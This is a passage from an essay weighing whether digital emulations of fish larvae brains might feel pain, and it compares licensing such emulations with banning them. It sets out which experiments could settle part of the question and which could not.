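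That argument holds only while the number of copies stays low. Suppose a copy has a 50 percent chance of feeling pain if larvae do. Two copies then carry the same expected harm as one live fish, and a laboratory that ran a thousand copies to spare ten larvae would increase the expected harm. Cheap emulations may well lead to new experiments without replacing many old ones. Researchers would also need live fish to check the model.

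Licensing would at least require a team to report how many copies it ran, for how long, what it did to them and how many live fish it spared. The team could still run the tests that show which details matter, and regulators could tighten the rules if an emulation began to show the trade-offs or lasting changes in motivation that people look for in animals. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a panel could realistically know most of the laboratories. It would know far less about hobbyists, and careful laboratories would do most of the paperwork.

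Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could establish fairly soon. If hungry larvae put up with more heat to reach food, the case for protecting their emulations would be stronger. If they never did, allowing the emulations would look more reasonable, though a failed test would not prove that larvae feel nothing. Experiments could also show whether components that matter in the fish also matter in mammalian circuits. If they usually don't, a ban on emulating the fish would sacrifice less knowledge about mammalian brains.

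Running emulations is the only way to learn other facts, such as how many live fish the copies replace and whether anyone outside the licensed laboratories runs them. Supporters of prohibition would rather not wait for that information, because by then the model may have spread too widely to control. Supporters of licensing think the information is worth collecting while only a few laboratories have the data.

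No planned experiment will show whether the right computation is enough for feeling. Someone who is confident that it isn't has no welfare reason to restrict an emulated fish on an ordinary computer, however many copies run. But if it might be enough, people have to decide how much research to give up to protect the emulated fish, when even a living one may feel nothing.
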